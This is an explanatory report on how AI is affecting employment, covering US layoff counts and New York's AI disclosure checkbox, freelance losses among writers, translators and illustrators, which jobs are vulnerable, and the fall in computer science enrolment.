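Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They attributed 20,992 of these, or 28%, to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to a summary of the count on the Chinese financial site 中财网 (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). Employers attributed 33% of the November cuts to market and economic conditions.

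The totals for the year show a clearer trend than a single month:

| Announced cuts, January–November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to AI | about 55,000 | 142,393 |
| All other reasons | about 1,116,000 | about 550,000 |
| AI's share | 5% | 21% |

Job cuts attributed to AI more than doubled, while all other cuts halved. Much of the fall in other cuts came from government, which had announced unusually many in 2025, so part of the rise in AI's share of job cuts is unrelated to AI.

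Challenger counts what employers say and doesn't test whether AI did the work of the people who left. It also includes cuts that are only planned. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer goods companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had 15,790. Procter & Gamble's plan therefore probably explains much of the November jump.

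According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said the employers citing AI in November included insurers and makers of consumer products, and that they linked AI to long-term plans. Technology companies still have the most job cuts for the year, with 178,450 for all reasons, up 16% from 2025. The industry totals don't show how many of the people cut were engineers.

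Few of the announced cuts have shown up as unemployment so far. New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, just as the November announcements jumped, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). But claims can stay low when employers stop hiring, because graduates who never found a first job usually can't claim benefits.

### New York's empty checkbox

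New York's official layoff notices show almost the opposite. Companies there with at least 50 employees must notify the state before laying off at least 25 people or a third of the staff at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*. Since March 2025, the notice form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that answer yes must name the technology, according to the National Law Review.

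None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in the first year ticked the box. By late May 2026 one company had, Nespresso, the state's labour department told Narayanan and Kapoor. The coffee company's layoffs affected 46 of the about 25,000 people covered by all the notices, or 0.2%. The equivalent share in Challenger's figures for the same period would be between 5% and 21%, although those figures cover the whole country.

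Employers have reasons to leave the box empty. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that sells software for managing layoffs, spoke of "real reputational risk" in blaming AI (Onwards HR, *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI*, 2025). A company that tells investors about AI may hope to look efficient, but it gains nothing by telling the labour department, and ticking the box invites further questions.

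Concern for reputation can't explain every empty box, since a company that has already publicly attributed its layoffs to AI has little reason to hide it on the form. Comparing each company's notices with what it told investors about the same layoffs would help test this explanation. An employer might also leave the box empty in good faith if it cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work next year. No technology has replaced anyone yet, so the employer may have nothing to name on the form.

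### Cuts made in anticipation

Narayanan and Kapoor summarise a survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide that *Harvard Business Review* published in January 2026. In the survey, 21% reported large cuts in headcount "in anticipation of" AI, and another 39% reported low or moderate ones. Only 2% reported large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

These are shares of executives, not jobs, so they don't show how many people lost work. The tenfold gap also applies only to large cuts, and may be narrower for smaller ones. Still, small differences in wording can't explain a gap that wide. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gives a similar account. He says nine out of ten companies planning AI layoffs tell him they have no tested AI application ready to take over. His figure comes from his conversations with companies, not from a survey.

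In another survey, by Resume Templates, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than admitting to money problems. This supports the view that AI is an excuse, but managers who emphasise AI may be exaggerating a real reason rather than inventing one. Resume Templates serves job seekers and benefits from publicity about layoffs.

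If AI is only an excuse, the same people would have lost their jobs anyway. If managers cut jobs because they believe AI will soon do the work, then AI has caused the losses, even if it never does the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence supports the second reading more than their label suggests. They argue that chief executives tend to overrate AI because they can build a quick prototype but don't see the work needed to turn it into a product, and they think this is true of Dorsey. But an executive who sincerely overrates AI isn't using it as an excuse. They also take the *Harvard Business Review* survey as a sign that executives have fallen for misleading stories about AI, which again makes belief in AI a cause of the cuts.

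Expectations about AI would also explain why junior adverts and junior hiring fell so soon after ChatGPT appeared, though so would the end of the boom. These expectations may affect hiring more than layoffs, since companies have mostly adjusted by hiring fewer people, and a manager who is unsure about AI can easily leave a position empty for a year. Both explanations probably apply to Block and Snap, which needed to save money and may have been willing to cut more jobs because they were confident in AI.

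Whether companies rehire should help to tell the explanations apart. Those that cut too much because they overrated AI will have to rehire, whereas those that used AI as an excuse to reverse overhiring will not. But if AI improves quickly enough to do the work after all, companies that overrated it may not need to rehire either, and cuts that began as guesses would look like sound decisions.

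## Which other professions have lost work so far

Outside software, the clearest losses are among freelance writers, translators and illustrators, who received fewer orders within months of ChatGPT's release. Evidence about salaried office workers is much thinner. The main exception is customer service, where employment of young workers has fallen. Layoff announcements are little help in identifying which professions have lost work, because they rarely list the occupations of those leaving.

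### Freelance writers, translators and illustrators

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) tracked about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, a platform where clients hire freelancers for short projects, from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers who offered writing, editing or proofreading got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than they would have if they had kept pace with freelancers in less affected occupations.

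Freelance designers and illustrators had almost identical losses (2.1% of jobs and 5.2% of earnings) after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. Those tools came out several months before ChatGPT and affected different people, so a single coincidental slump is less likely to explain both results. The average freelancer in the data earned only around $200 a month on the platform, so a 5.2% loss is about $10 a month.

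*Who is AI replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, counts clients' posts instead of freelancers' jobs. It covers 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for easily automated writing and coding work fell 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Posts for image creation fell 17% after AI image generators were released.

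Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, used a finer breakdown. They sorted more than 3 million posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups by the skills that clients asked for. With the help of an AI model, they labelled 12 groups as work that AI could replace, 59 as work it could complement and 45 as unaffected. Posts in the replaceable groups fell 25% relative to the unaffected ones. The individual groups varied widely:

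| Type of project | Change in posts relative to trend |
|---|---|
| Writing "About us" pages | −59% |
| Writing for real estate | −52% |
| Translation, Western European languages | −23% |
| Machine learning | +24% |
| AI-powered chatbots | +179% |

Much of the 25% gap comes from growth in posts for unaffected work. Posts for replaceable work fell by only 7%, which implies that posts for unaffected work grew by about 24% (0.93 ÷ 0.75 = 1.24). If something other than AI caused that growth and would not have raised demand for writing, the 25% gap overstates how much work writers lost to AI.

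The 2% fall found by Hui and colleagues is much smaller than these figures, but they measured jobs per freelancer. Suppose 100 writers share 100 jobs a month. If clients order only 80 jobs and 15 writers give up, total jobs fall by 20%, but jobs per remaining writer fall by only 6%. The study also included only freelancers who still had an active profile in April 2023, so it missed people who had closed their accounts. Its data end five months after ChatGPT's release.

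*AI and Jobs* (2023) reports that translators' work volume and earnings on a freelance platform fell significantly after ChatGPT appeared, while those of web developers rose. It explains the difference with an "inflection point", when AI becomes good enough to do the job alone. Improvements in AI help freelancers produce more until that point, then reduce the work available to them. On this account, the web developers' gains could reverse as AI improves. Hui and colleagues cite research by Yilmaz and colleagues showing that Google's machine translation had already reduced translators' employment before ChatGPT.

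It is unclear whether skill protects freelancers from losing work to AI. Hui and colleagues found that people with better reviews and higher past earnings lost at least as much work as others. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for novices fell in work that AI complements. They also cite a study of a design platform where weaker designers left and stronger ones moved to more complex projects.

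Prices may fall even for the work that remains. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. One said his community had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people now charge $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then design templates and AI. Another said that clients justify low offers by telling her, "I can do this with AI, too," a claim that can lower the price even if it is false. Only three of the 30 described such price pressure directly, so the interviews show how prices can fall but don't establish how common this is.

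### Why freelance markets react first

A company that wants fewer blog posts from a freelancer can stop ordering them. Hui and colleagues chose to study Upwork partly because clients there renegotiate and rehire frequently. Brookings, a US think tank, points out that ordinary employment contracts adjust more slowly and that salaried jobs mix many tasks, such as answering emails, attending meetings and managing people. AI that writes good text can therefore replace a whole freelance order but only part of a staff writer's job.

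Teutloff and colleagues found that the fall in replaceable work was concentrated in projects lasting one to three weeks, which fits this explanation. Freelance losses are therefore a good early sign of which tasks clients will hand to AI, but a weaker sign of what will happen to employees who do those tasks as part of a larger job.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracks spending by customers of Ramp, Stevens's employer, which handles other businesses' cards and bills. The share they spent on freelance platforms fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share they spent on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none three years later.

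Some of these companies would have stopped buying freelance work anyway. Growing companies often replace freelancers with permanent staff, and because the group was chosen for buying freelance work in 2022, the number of buyers in it could only stay the same or fall. Spending on the platforms also kept growing until about mid-2024, which means much of the early fall in its share came from faster growth in other spending.

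Stevens estimates that the companies most reliant on freelancers spent $0.03 more on AI for every $1 they cut from freelance work, compared with $0.30 for a less reliant group. The lower figure rests on the assumption that AI replaced all the lost work. In these data, a company that stopped publishing a blog would look just as efficient as one that used AI to write it.

### Freelance orders in 2026

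The studies of posts and jobs above end in 2023. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, bring the picture up to the first half of 2026. They work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if AI and freelancers appear to go well together. The last column below is the change in each category's share as a percentage of its level a year earlier:

| Kind of work | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change in a year, percentage points | Relative change |
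|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.27% | −0.57 | −31% |
| Data entry and transcription | 1.09% | −0.30 | −22% |
| Financial planning | 0.37% | −0.10 | −21% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.41% | −0.10 | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.10% | −0.14 | −11% |
| Virtual assistance | 3.20% | −0.19 | −6% |
| Accounting and bookkeeping | 3.80% | −0.16 | −4% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | −0.14 | −1% |
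| Digital marketing | 8.51% | +0.19 | +2% |
| Customer service and tech support | 1.23% | +0.11 | +10% |
| Video and animation | 9.98% | +1.38 | +16% |

Content writing had already been shrinking for years, and it lost almost a third of its share in the latest year. Illustration lost much more of its share than graphic design did, perhaps because design projects often include revisions and print-ready files, while an illustration is a single image. Video work grew even though AI can generate video, possibly because clients still want someone to edit and finish it.

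These figures are shares of orders, so a category can gain share and still lose orders if the total shrinks. Total posts on Upwork fell between early 2023 and early 2025, and posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast. If the total fell by 10%, for example, digital marketing's 2% gain in share would mean about 8% fewer orders. The gains in marketing and customer service therefore don't prove that freelancers in those fields have more work.

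### Customer service and office jobs

The best evidence of lost salaried jobs is in customer service. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found in ADP payroll records that employment of customer service representatives aged 22 to 25 has fallen substantially. Employment of young home health aides, whose work AI can do very little of, has grown.

The best figures for clerical work are the falls in freelance data entry and virtual assistance, but there is also some evidence from regular employment. *AI is transforming job profiles* (2026), a research summary from the German science news service idw, reports that AI progress over the past decade had little or no effect on total employment. However, AI for translation and text editing hurt office and administrative occupations, especially those requiring mid-level skills. You would expect this if AI takes over the letters and records that fill much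 of a clerk's day.

In accounting and finance, the freelance losses are small. Bookkeeping lost 4% of its share in a year. Financial planning fell 21%, but it makes up fewer than one in 250 posts. People may be asking ChatGPT about their savings instead of hiring a planner. Neither figure covers junior accountants and analysts at large firms.

Legal work has grown as a share of Upwork posts. In the year to early 2026, corporate and contract law's share of all posts rose by 0.49 percentage points, and international and immigration law's rose by 0.41. Some of these clients may want a lawyer to check a document that AI drafted. The posts provide little evidence about paralegals and junior lawyers, who mostly work inside law firms and prepare documents for someone else to sign. The freelance data also excludes salaried designers, marketers and translators.

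### Do exposure scores predict losses?

Across workers of all ages, exposure scores have been a weak guide to changes in employment. Since ChatGPT's release, employment in the ADP data has grown 1.1% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed fifth, according to the Stanford lab.

The lab's summary of other research reports similar findings. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment in the monthly household survey, and a follow-up that accounted for other differences between occupations found none. Eckhardt and Goldschlag also found no overall effect. Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose in more exposed sectors up to 2024.

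Young workers are the exception. Their employment has fallen in exposed occupations and grown in the others. But people aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the lab's sample in November 2022, so even a 20% fall across the whole age group would lower total employment by about 1.5%, which a study of all ages could easily miss.

Even for young workers, an exposure score does not reliably predict whether employment in a single occupation will rise or fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young employment rose in about 30% of the most exposed occupations and about 60% of the least exposed. Students who avoided every highly exposed occupation would therefore rule out many in which young employment was growing.

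The timing is also disputed. Frank, Javadian Sabet and Simon (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, use the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues to study unemployment risk. If exposed jobs were already getting worse, a comparison that starts in November 2022 will attribute an older trend to AI. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, describes other data in which claims for unemployment benefits rose among some highly exposed workers. These workers were highly educated, lived in San Francisco or worked in technology, so a technology slump could explain much of the rise.

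In freelance markets, actual use of AI predicts losses fairly well. Chin and colleagues compared how common each of 63 kinds of work was in ChatGPT conversations and in Upwork posts. In 43 of them, the pattern fit people replacing freelancers with ChatGPT. Either the work was common in ChatGPT conversations and lost share of Upwork posts, or it was uncommon and gained share. Guessing would have been right for about 32. The other 20 went the opposite way, including six that gained share despite heavy ChatGPT use.

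ChatGPT use is an imperfect measure of competition because it includes personal conversations. Customer service and tech support account for 6.5% of conversations, but many of those users may be fixing their own computers.

### What makes an exposed job vulnerable

Two jobs with the same score can have different prospects because one is easier for employers to split up. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job as two tasks. If the job is easy to split, which they call a "weak bundle", AI takes over one task and a person does the other. In a "strong bundle", AI helps with one task, but the same person still has to do both.

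Suppose a translator spends six hours translating a contract and two hours checking it. If AI does the translation and the check still takes two hours, the agency needs a quarter as many translators for the same number of contracts. It would need four times as many contracts to keep them all employed. Suppose a radiologist spends six hours reading scans and two hours discussing them with surgeons. If the discussion is only useful when the radiologist has studied the scans, the hospital can't give the reading to AI and keep the radiologist just for the discussion.

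Whether the translators lose their jobs depends on how much more translation customers buy when its price falls. Garicano and colleagues conclude that splitting a job reduces demand for workers if customers' demand for the product is inelastic enough.

AI is also easier to use in place of a person when the buyer can quickly judge the result. Hui and colleagues note that someone who needs copyediting can paste the text into ChatGPT and evaluate the output immediately. Legal responsibility makes replacement harder. According to Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'*, a digest of the economists' argument, employers can't easily split a job when one person must accept liability for all of it.

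The most vulnerable jobs therefore have tasks that can be separated from one another, results that are easy to check, demand that grows little when prices fall, and no licence or personal liability. These conditions come from theory and known cases, so fitting those cases is weaker evidence than correctly predicting new ones would be.

Handling simple customer service enquiries meets all four conditions. Each enquiry is a separate piece of work, the customer soon knows whether the answer solved the problem, and representatives don't need a licence. Demand is probably inelastic, since people mostly contact a company when something has gone wrong. Hasan cites an experiment in which an AI assistant raised support agents' productivity by 15%. If the number of enquiries stays the same, a company with that gain needs 13% fewer agents (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87). Difficult complaints are harder to hand over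 to AI, so some jobs should remain even if AI answers all routine questions.

In law, a licence protects the lawyer who signs a document from losing work to AI more than it protects the paralegal who prepares it. The lawyer is responsible for the signed document, and a client may not discover a bad clause until a dispute years later. The lawyer can check a junior's draft much sooner, which also makes it easier to get the draft from AI. Unmet demand could help both lawyers and paralegals, because many people and small businesses can't afford a lawyer at current prices.

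Medicine is the best protected of the four. Radiology is now among the best-paid specialties and hiring is at record levels, according to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases. Growing demand for scans may also explain some of the hiring, so the hiring doesn't prove that this mix of tasks protected them. Medical office staff who transcribe notes or enter data have much less protection than doctors.

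Software engineering is closer to customer service than to medicine on three of the conditions. Most engineers need no licence, automated tests can check much of their code, and a well-described bug fix is easy to separate from the rest of the job, though judging how a whole system should work is harder to separate. One developer told Hasan that clients often build 60% to 70% of a project with AI, get stuck and then need a fairly senior person to finish it. Engineers' best protection is elastic demand for software. If demand proves inelastic, they have fewer legal and professional barriers protecting them than doctors or lawyers do.

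### Who could find other work

Losing a job costs some people much more than others. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, rated 356 US occupations on how well their workers could cope with it. The index has four parts:

- savings that people can use quickly, after subtracting debts
- how well their skills transfer to other occupations, especially growing ones
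- how many jobs there are where they live
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which counts against an occupation

Each part rests on earlier research. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, workers aged 51 to 65 were still 3.4 percentage points less likely to be employed four years after a mass layoff, while those under 50 had almost no lasting loss. In another, skills that were 10 percentage points more transferable reduced the loss of earnings by 1% to 4%.

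Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above average on the index of capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in the bottom quarter for adaptability, and most of them are clerical and administrative workers. Their share of the workforce is highest in college towns and state capitals in the Midwest and Mountain West, though big cities have more of them in total. Web designers and secretaries, for example, are both highly exposed but have very different chances of adapting (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

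The index is more informative about people who might lose a job than about people who never get one. It counts a young workforce as an advantage, yet the clearest employment losses so far are among people in their early twenties. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that even a modest loss of pay early in a career can add up over decades. Individuals also differ from their occupation's average, so a web designer with no savings may be worse off than a secretary who owns a house.

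Secretaries and data entry clerks are therefore highly exposed and have few good alternatives, but there is stronger evidence that writers, translators and young customer service workers have actually lost work. In the table, "not covered" means that the studies discussed above don't measure the outcome, so people may still have lost work.

| Occupation | Task overlap with AI | Actual AI use | Observed loss of work |
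|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | High | High in Claude data | Jobs fell at ages 22–25; freelance share rose |
| Translators | High | High in Copilot data | Freelance orders and earnings fell; salaried jobs not covered |
| Writers and editors | High | High; content writing is 14.5% of ChatGPT conversations | Freelance orders, jobs and earnings fell; salaried jobs not covered |
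| Illustrators and graphic designers | Depends on image tools | Art and illustration is 5.9% of ChatGPT conversations | Freelance orders, jobs and earnings fell; salaried jobs not covered |
| Secretaries and data entry clerks | High | High for data entry, moderate for secretaries | Freelance share fell; some evidence of harm to office jobs, size not covered |
| Bookkeepers and accountants | High if extra software counts | 0.9% of ChatGPT conversations; specialist tools not covered | Freelance share fell slightly; salaried jobs not covered |
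| Financial analysts | Not covered | High in Claude data | Not covered |
| Paralegals | Moderate in 2023 ratings, high in 2026 ratings | Low in Copilot data; specialist tools not covered | Not covered |
| Lawyers | Not covered | Fairly low in Copilot data; specialist tools not covered | Freelance share rose; salaried jobs not covered |
| Marketing staff | High for market research analysts | Digital marketing is 0.9% of ChatGPT conversations | Freelance share rose for digital marketing and fell for market research; salaried jobs not covered |

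## Computer science enrolment: how far it has fallen and why

Employers are hiring fewer young developers, and fewer students are studying computer science. US four-year colleges had about 606,000 undergraduates in computer and information sciences in autumn 2025, 8.1% fewer than a year earlier, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). No other major had lost so much in one year since at least 2020, and computer science fell from the fourth-largest undergraduate major to the sixth, according to The Washington Post's *Fewer students choose computer science*.

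### How large the fall is

The Clearinghouse is a nonprofit that collects records from colleges with 97% of US enrolments. The figures below, which compare each term with the same term a year before, come from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) and *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), and from the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026):

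| Computing students | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026, preliminary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year colleges | −8.1% | −8.4% | −12.4% |
| Colleges that award mainly two-year degrees and some bachelor's degrees | −3.6% | −9.3% | not given |
| Two-year colleges | not given | −11.2% | −12.3% |
| Graduate programmes | −14.0% | not given | −10.4% |

Two *Fortune* articles, *Computer science enrollment is plunging* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (Gioino, 2026), report a much smaller fall of 3.6% for autumn 2025, but that figure covers only the colleges in the second row. Comparing it with the 8.4% for four-year colleges in spring makes the decline seem to have more than doubled within months, when it hardly changed. Adding the 8.1% and 8.4% together would also be misleading, because they mostly describe the same students.

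The autumn 2026 figures are less certain. *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* (Palmer and Knott, 2026) is based on data from only about 46% of institutions, and the final count is due in January. But the preliminary estimate for 2025 was close to the final one. *As Headwinds Abound, College Enrollment Ticked Up This Fall* (Picciano) put the fall in computing enrolment at four-year colleges at 7.7%, and the final figure was 8.1%. If the new estimate is about as accurate, four-year colleges have lost about a fifth of their computing undergraduates in two years, from about 659,000 to about 531,000. Total undergraduate enrolment grew slightly over the same period.

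A drop in new students alone is unlikely to explain an 8% fall in total enrolment. Suppose a college has 100 computing students in each of four year groups. If only the entering group shrank, it would have to fall by 32%, to 68 students, for the total to fall 8%. The number of new computer science students fell 13%, by the best available figure, so many students already in the major probably left it too.

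Most students who left computer science seem to have changed subject and stayed in college. The National Student Clearinghouse found that 85.0% of students who started a computer science bachelor's degree in autumn 2024 were still in college a year later. That was the lowest rate among the ten largest fields, but only 1.3 percentage points below the rate for computer science students who started in 2022.

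### Fewer new students and record numbers of degrees

The 13% comes from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers US and Canadian departments that award PhDs in computing. Three of its results for bachelor's programmes, all based on departments that report year after year, seem to conflict:

- New students in computer science fell 12.9%.
- New students across all computing majors rose 1.2%, from 38,837 to 39,313.
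- Degrees across all computing majors rose 11.9%, from 41,058 to 45,932.

The first two can both be true because computing also includes computer engineering and information degrees. Computer science accounts for roughly 70% of the bachelor's degrees. If it also had 70 of every 100 new computing students in 2024, a 12.9% fall would leave it with 61, and the other majors would have to grow from 30 to about 40 to keep the total level. A one-year rise of about a third seems too large to be entirely real. The Computing Research Association used a broader sample of departments for the all-computing figures than for its longer-run trends, which probably explains part of the gap.

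The number of degrees rose because most 2025 graduates had enrolled by 2021, when the boom was near its height. Total enrolment changes sooner than the number of degrees but later than admissions. It fell 3.1% across all computing majors, as an unusually large class graduated and a smaller one entered.

The survey doesn't separate Canada from the United States. Separate figures would help identify the causes, because Canadian students read the same news about AI but US visa rules don't affect Canadian universities.

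The University of California had 12,652 computer science undergraduates in 2025, 6% fewer than in 2024 and 9% fewer than in 2023, according to TechSpot. That is still nearly twice as many as a decade ago. The decline there began a year before the national one. Some of it may be due to administrative changes. The Merced campus lost computing students after it introduced a separate electrical engineering major, and Berkeley changed how students declare computer science.

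### Data science, engineering and AI degrees

Students who gave up computer science may have chosen a similar subject. The Washington Post reports that data science and data analytics had more than 35,000 students in autumn 2025, up from a few hundred in 2020. The National Student Clearinghouse counts nearly 80,000, probably because it includes graduate students. The federal classification of degrees added these subjects only in 2020, so some of the growth must come from existing programmes being reclassified.

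These subjects are too small to have absorbed most of the loss. An increase of 35,000 over five years averages 7,000 a year, while computer science lost about 54,000 students in one year. Even if data science grew by twice its yearly average in 2025, it would account for only about a quarter of that loss.

Some students who would have chosen computer science may be choosing engineering instead. Engineering enrolment rose 7.3% in autumn 2025, with increases of 11% in mechanical and 14% in electrical engineering. An admissions consultant told the San Francisco Chronicle that parents who used to push for computer science now favour fields that feel "more tangible", TechSpot reports. But enrolment totals don't track individual students, so they can't show how many of the additional engineering students would otherwise have studied computing.

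AI degrees are spreading too. The University of California's San Diego campus launched the state's first undergraduate AI major, which attracts about one in five applications to the computer science department. San Diego was also the exception to the decline across the university's campuses. Northwestern University is adding an AI major to its popular AI minor, according to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026). But students switching from computer science to AI can't explain the national fall, because the federal classification counts both under computer and information sciences.

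Interest in computing courses has held up better than interest in computing degrees. Northwestern has fewer new computer science majors, but its department teaches so many students from other subjects that it is trying to hire three more professors. The University of Florida offers more than 200 AI-related courses, which 14,000 students take each year. A psychology student who takes two of these courses learns something about AI but doesn't add to the supply of trained software engineers.

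### What happens to computing graduates

Computing graduates have unusually high unemployment and unusually good jobs when they find one. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes both measures for 73 majors, covering graduates aged 22 to 27. The figures below are from Skinner and VnExpress' *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*:

| Graduates aged 22–27, 2024 | Unemployed | In jobs that don't usually need a degree |
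|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7.0% | under 20% |
| Computer engineering | 7.8% | under 20% |
| All majors | about 5–6% in 2026 | about 42% |

A year earlier, the unemployment rates were 6.1% for computer science and 7.5% for computer engineering, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading*.

Computer science is still a better route to a graduate job than most subjects, but it is a worse one than it used to be and carries a higher risk of unemployment. Of 100 computer science graduates in the labour market, 7 are unemployed and fewer than 19 work in jobs that don't usually need a degree, which leaves at least 74 in graduate jobs. The equivalent figure for all recent graduates is about 55. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) point out in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* that graduates in philosophy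 and art history are more likely to have a job than those in computer science, but that comparison includes jobs that don't usually need a degree.

The New York Fed (2026) updates its figures by major only once a year, and the latest describe 2024. Newer figures exist only for recent graduates as a whole. Their unemployment rate was 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026 and 5.2% in the November update, with 42.5% in jobs that don't usually need a degree, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). AI is not the only cause of the weak market for graduates. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) dates the start of their disadvantage to early 2019.

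Census Bureau research found that after ChatGPT's release, initial earnings fell 13% for graduates in the tenth of majors most exposed to AI. That is about as much as economists would expect in a severe recession, according to Gioino. About half of the loss came from lower pay within the same industries, and the rest came from graduates moving into lower-paying ones such as restaurants and retail. The loss shrinks over the following years but doesn't disappear.

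The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* seems to contradict this, reporting that the share of young computer science graduates working in computer and mathematical occupations was less than a percentage point lower in 2023–2024 than before the pandemic. The two results are compatible if the damage is concentrated among new graduates. The Census researchers measured the first months after graduation, while the think tank looked at all young graduates, many of whom found work during the boom.

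### Fear of AI, and what surveys can prove

In a survey by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, 42% of bachelor's students said they had reconsidered their major because of AI, and 16% of students said they had changed majors. Gallup still concludes that AI is "not yet the primary driver" of students' academic decisions.

The survey didn't ask which way AI had pushed students, as the Economic Innovation Group points out. One student might leave computer science because AI writes code, while another might take it up to work on AI. There is some evidence of the second kind of move in Poets & Quants' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* (2026), which reports that an especially high share of students in technology programmes, 25%, had switched because of AI. The survey recorded what students were studying at the time, so those who had left technology would appear under their new subject.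 Some of the 25% must therefore have moved into technology or from one technical subject to another.

*Excited, Skeptical, or Worried* (2025), a smaller survey of 80 high school students, found almost no net effect. Generative AI had made 11% say they were more likely to study computing and 10% say they were less likely. With so few students, the true difference could easily be 8 or 9 points in either direction, so the result is compatible with the fall in US enrolment.

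Even a large survey can't show what students would have chosen without AI, and students might not give their real reasons. Someone who found the mathematics too hard might cite the job market instead. A better test is to give randomly chosen students information about AI and see what they apply for. Cullen and colleagues (2026) have registered such an experiment in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*. Some students read an optimistic or a pessimistic account of AI's effect on jobs, others get exposure estimates for two fields they are considering, and a control group gets nothing. The researchers may also link the answers to enrolment records. The experiment would show whether information about AI can change students' choices, but one short text can't fully reproduce the effect of three years of headlines.

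If students were avoiding AI-exposed fields in general, enrolment should be falling in all the highly exposed ones. *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence* (Light, 2026) uses data from 1,019 US colleges to score 52 fields by how far the tasks in their course descriptions overlap with what language models can do. By 2025–26, a field one standard deviation more exposed had lost about 1.5% of its enrolment relative to others. This effect is statistically significant but far smaller than the fall in computer science.

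Statistics, data science and computer science top Light's exposure ranking, yet data science is growing quickly. The Economic Innovation Group also finds that enrolment in the most exposed group of degrees was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017, because gains in engineering and business outweighed the loss in computing.

Goldman Sachs economists reached a different conclusion, according to *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They found that computer science and computer programming each lost more than 10% of their students in 2025–26 while healthcare and engineering gained about 3%, and they interpreted this as students moving away from AI. The larger falls probably reflect narrower definitions of the two majors. The interpretation depends on how one classifies engineering, which Goldman treats as relatively safe and the Economic Innovation Group ranks among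 the most exposed.

So students seem to be reacting to news about programming jobs, and much less to AI exposure as researchers measure it. The timing also suggests that the job market is the more immediate cause. Hiring of young people fell within months of ChatGPT's release, but computer science enrolment kept growing until 2025, by which time students had seen several graduating classes struggle to find work. Goldman's economists note that choices of major have usually taken a few years to respond to the job market.

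The two causes are hard to separate any further, because AI may be one reason that graduates are struggling. Another reason is that there are more graduates. Hollingsworth and Forster report that the number of recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering tripled in a decade to about 362,000 in 2024. A Houston-area student told The Washington Post that competition between peers was probably the largest factor in his choice of mechanical engineering.

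### Visas and graduate students

Visa limits can't explain the fall among undergraduates. The number of international undergraduates in the United States rose 3.2% in autumn 2025 and was up 3.9% in spring 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring 2026 Enrollment Trends*.

Graduate computing enrolment fell 14.0% to about 190,000 in autumn 2025. Total enrolment in computer science master's degrees fell about 26% at the departments in the Taulbee Survey. The Computing Research Association attributes this drop to fewer new students, the graduation of the large classes admitted in 2021 and 2022, and visa and immigration problems. International students make up more than half of new master's students in some departments.

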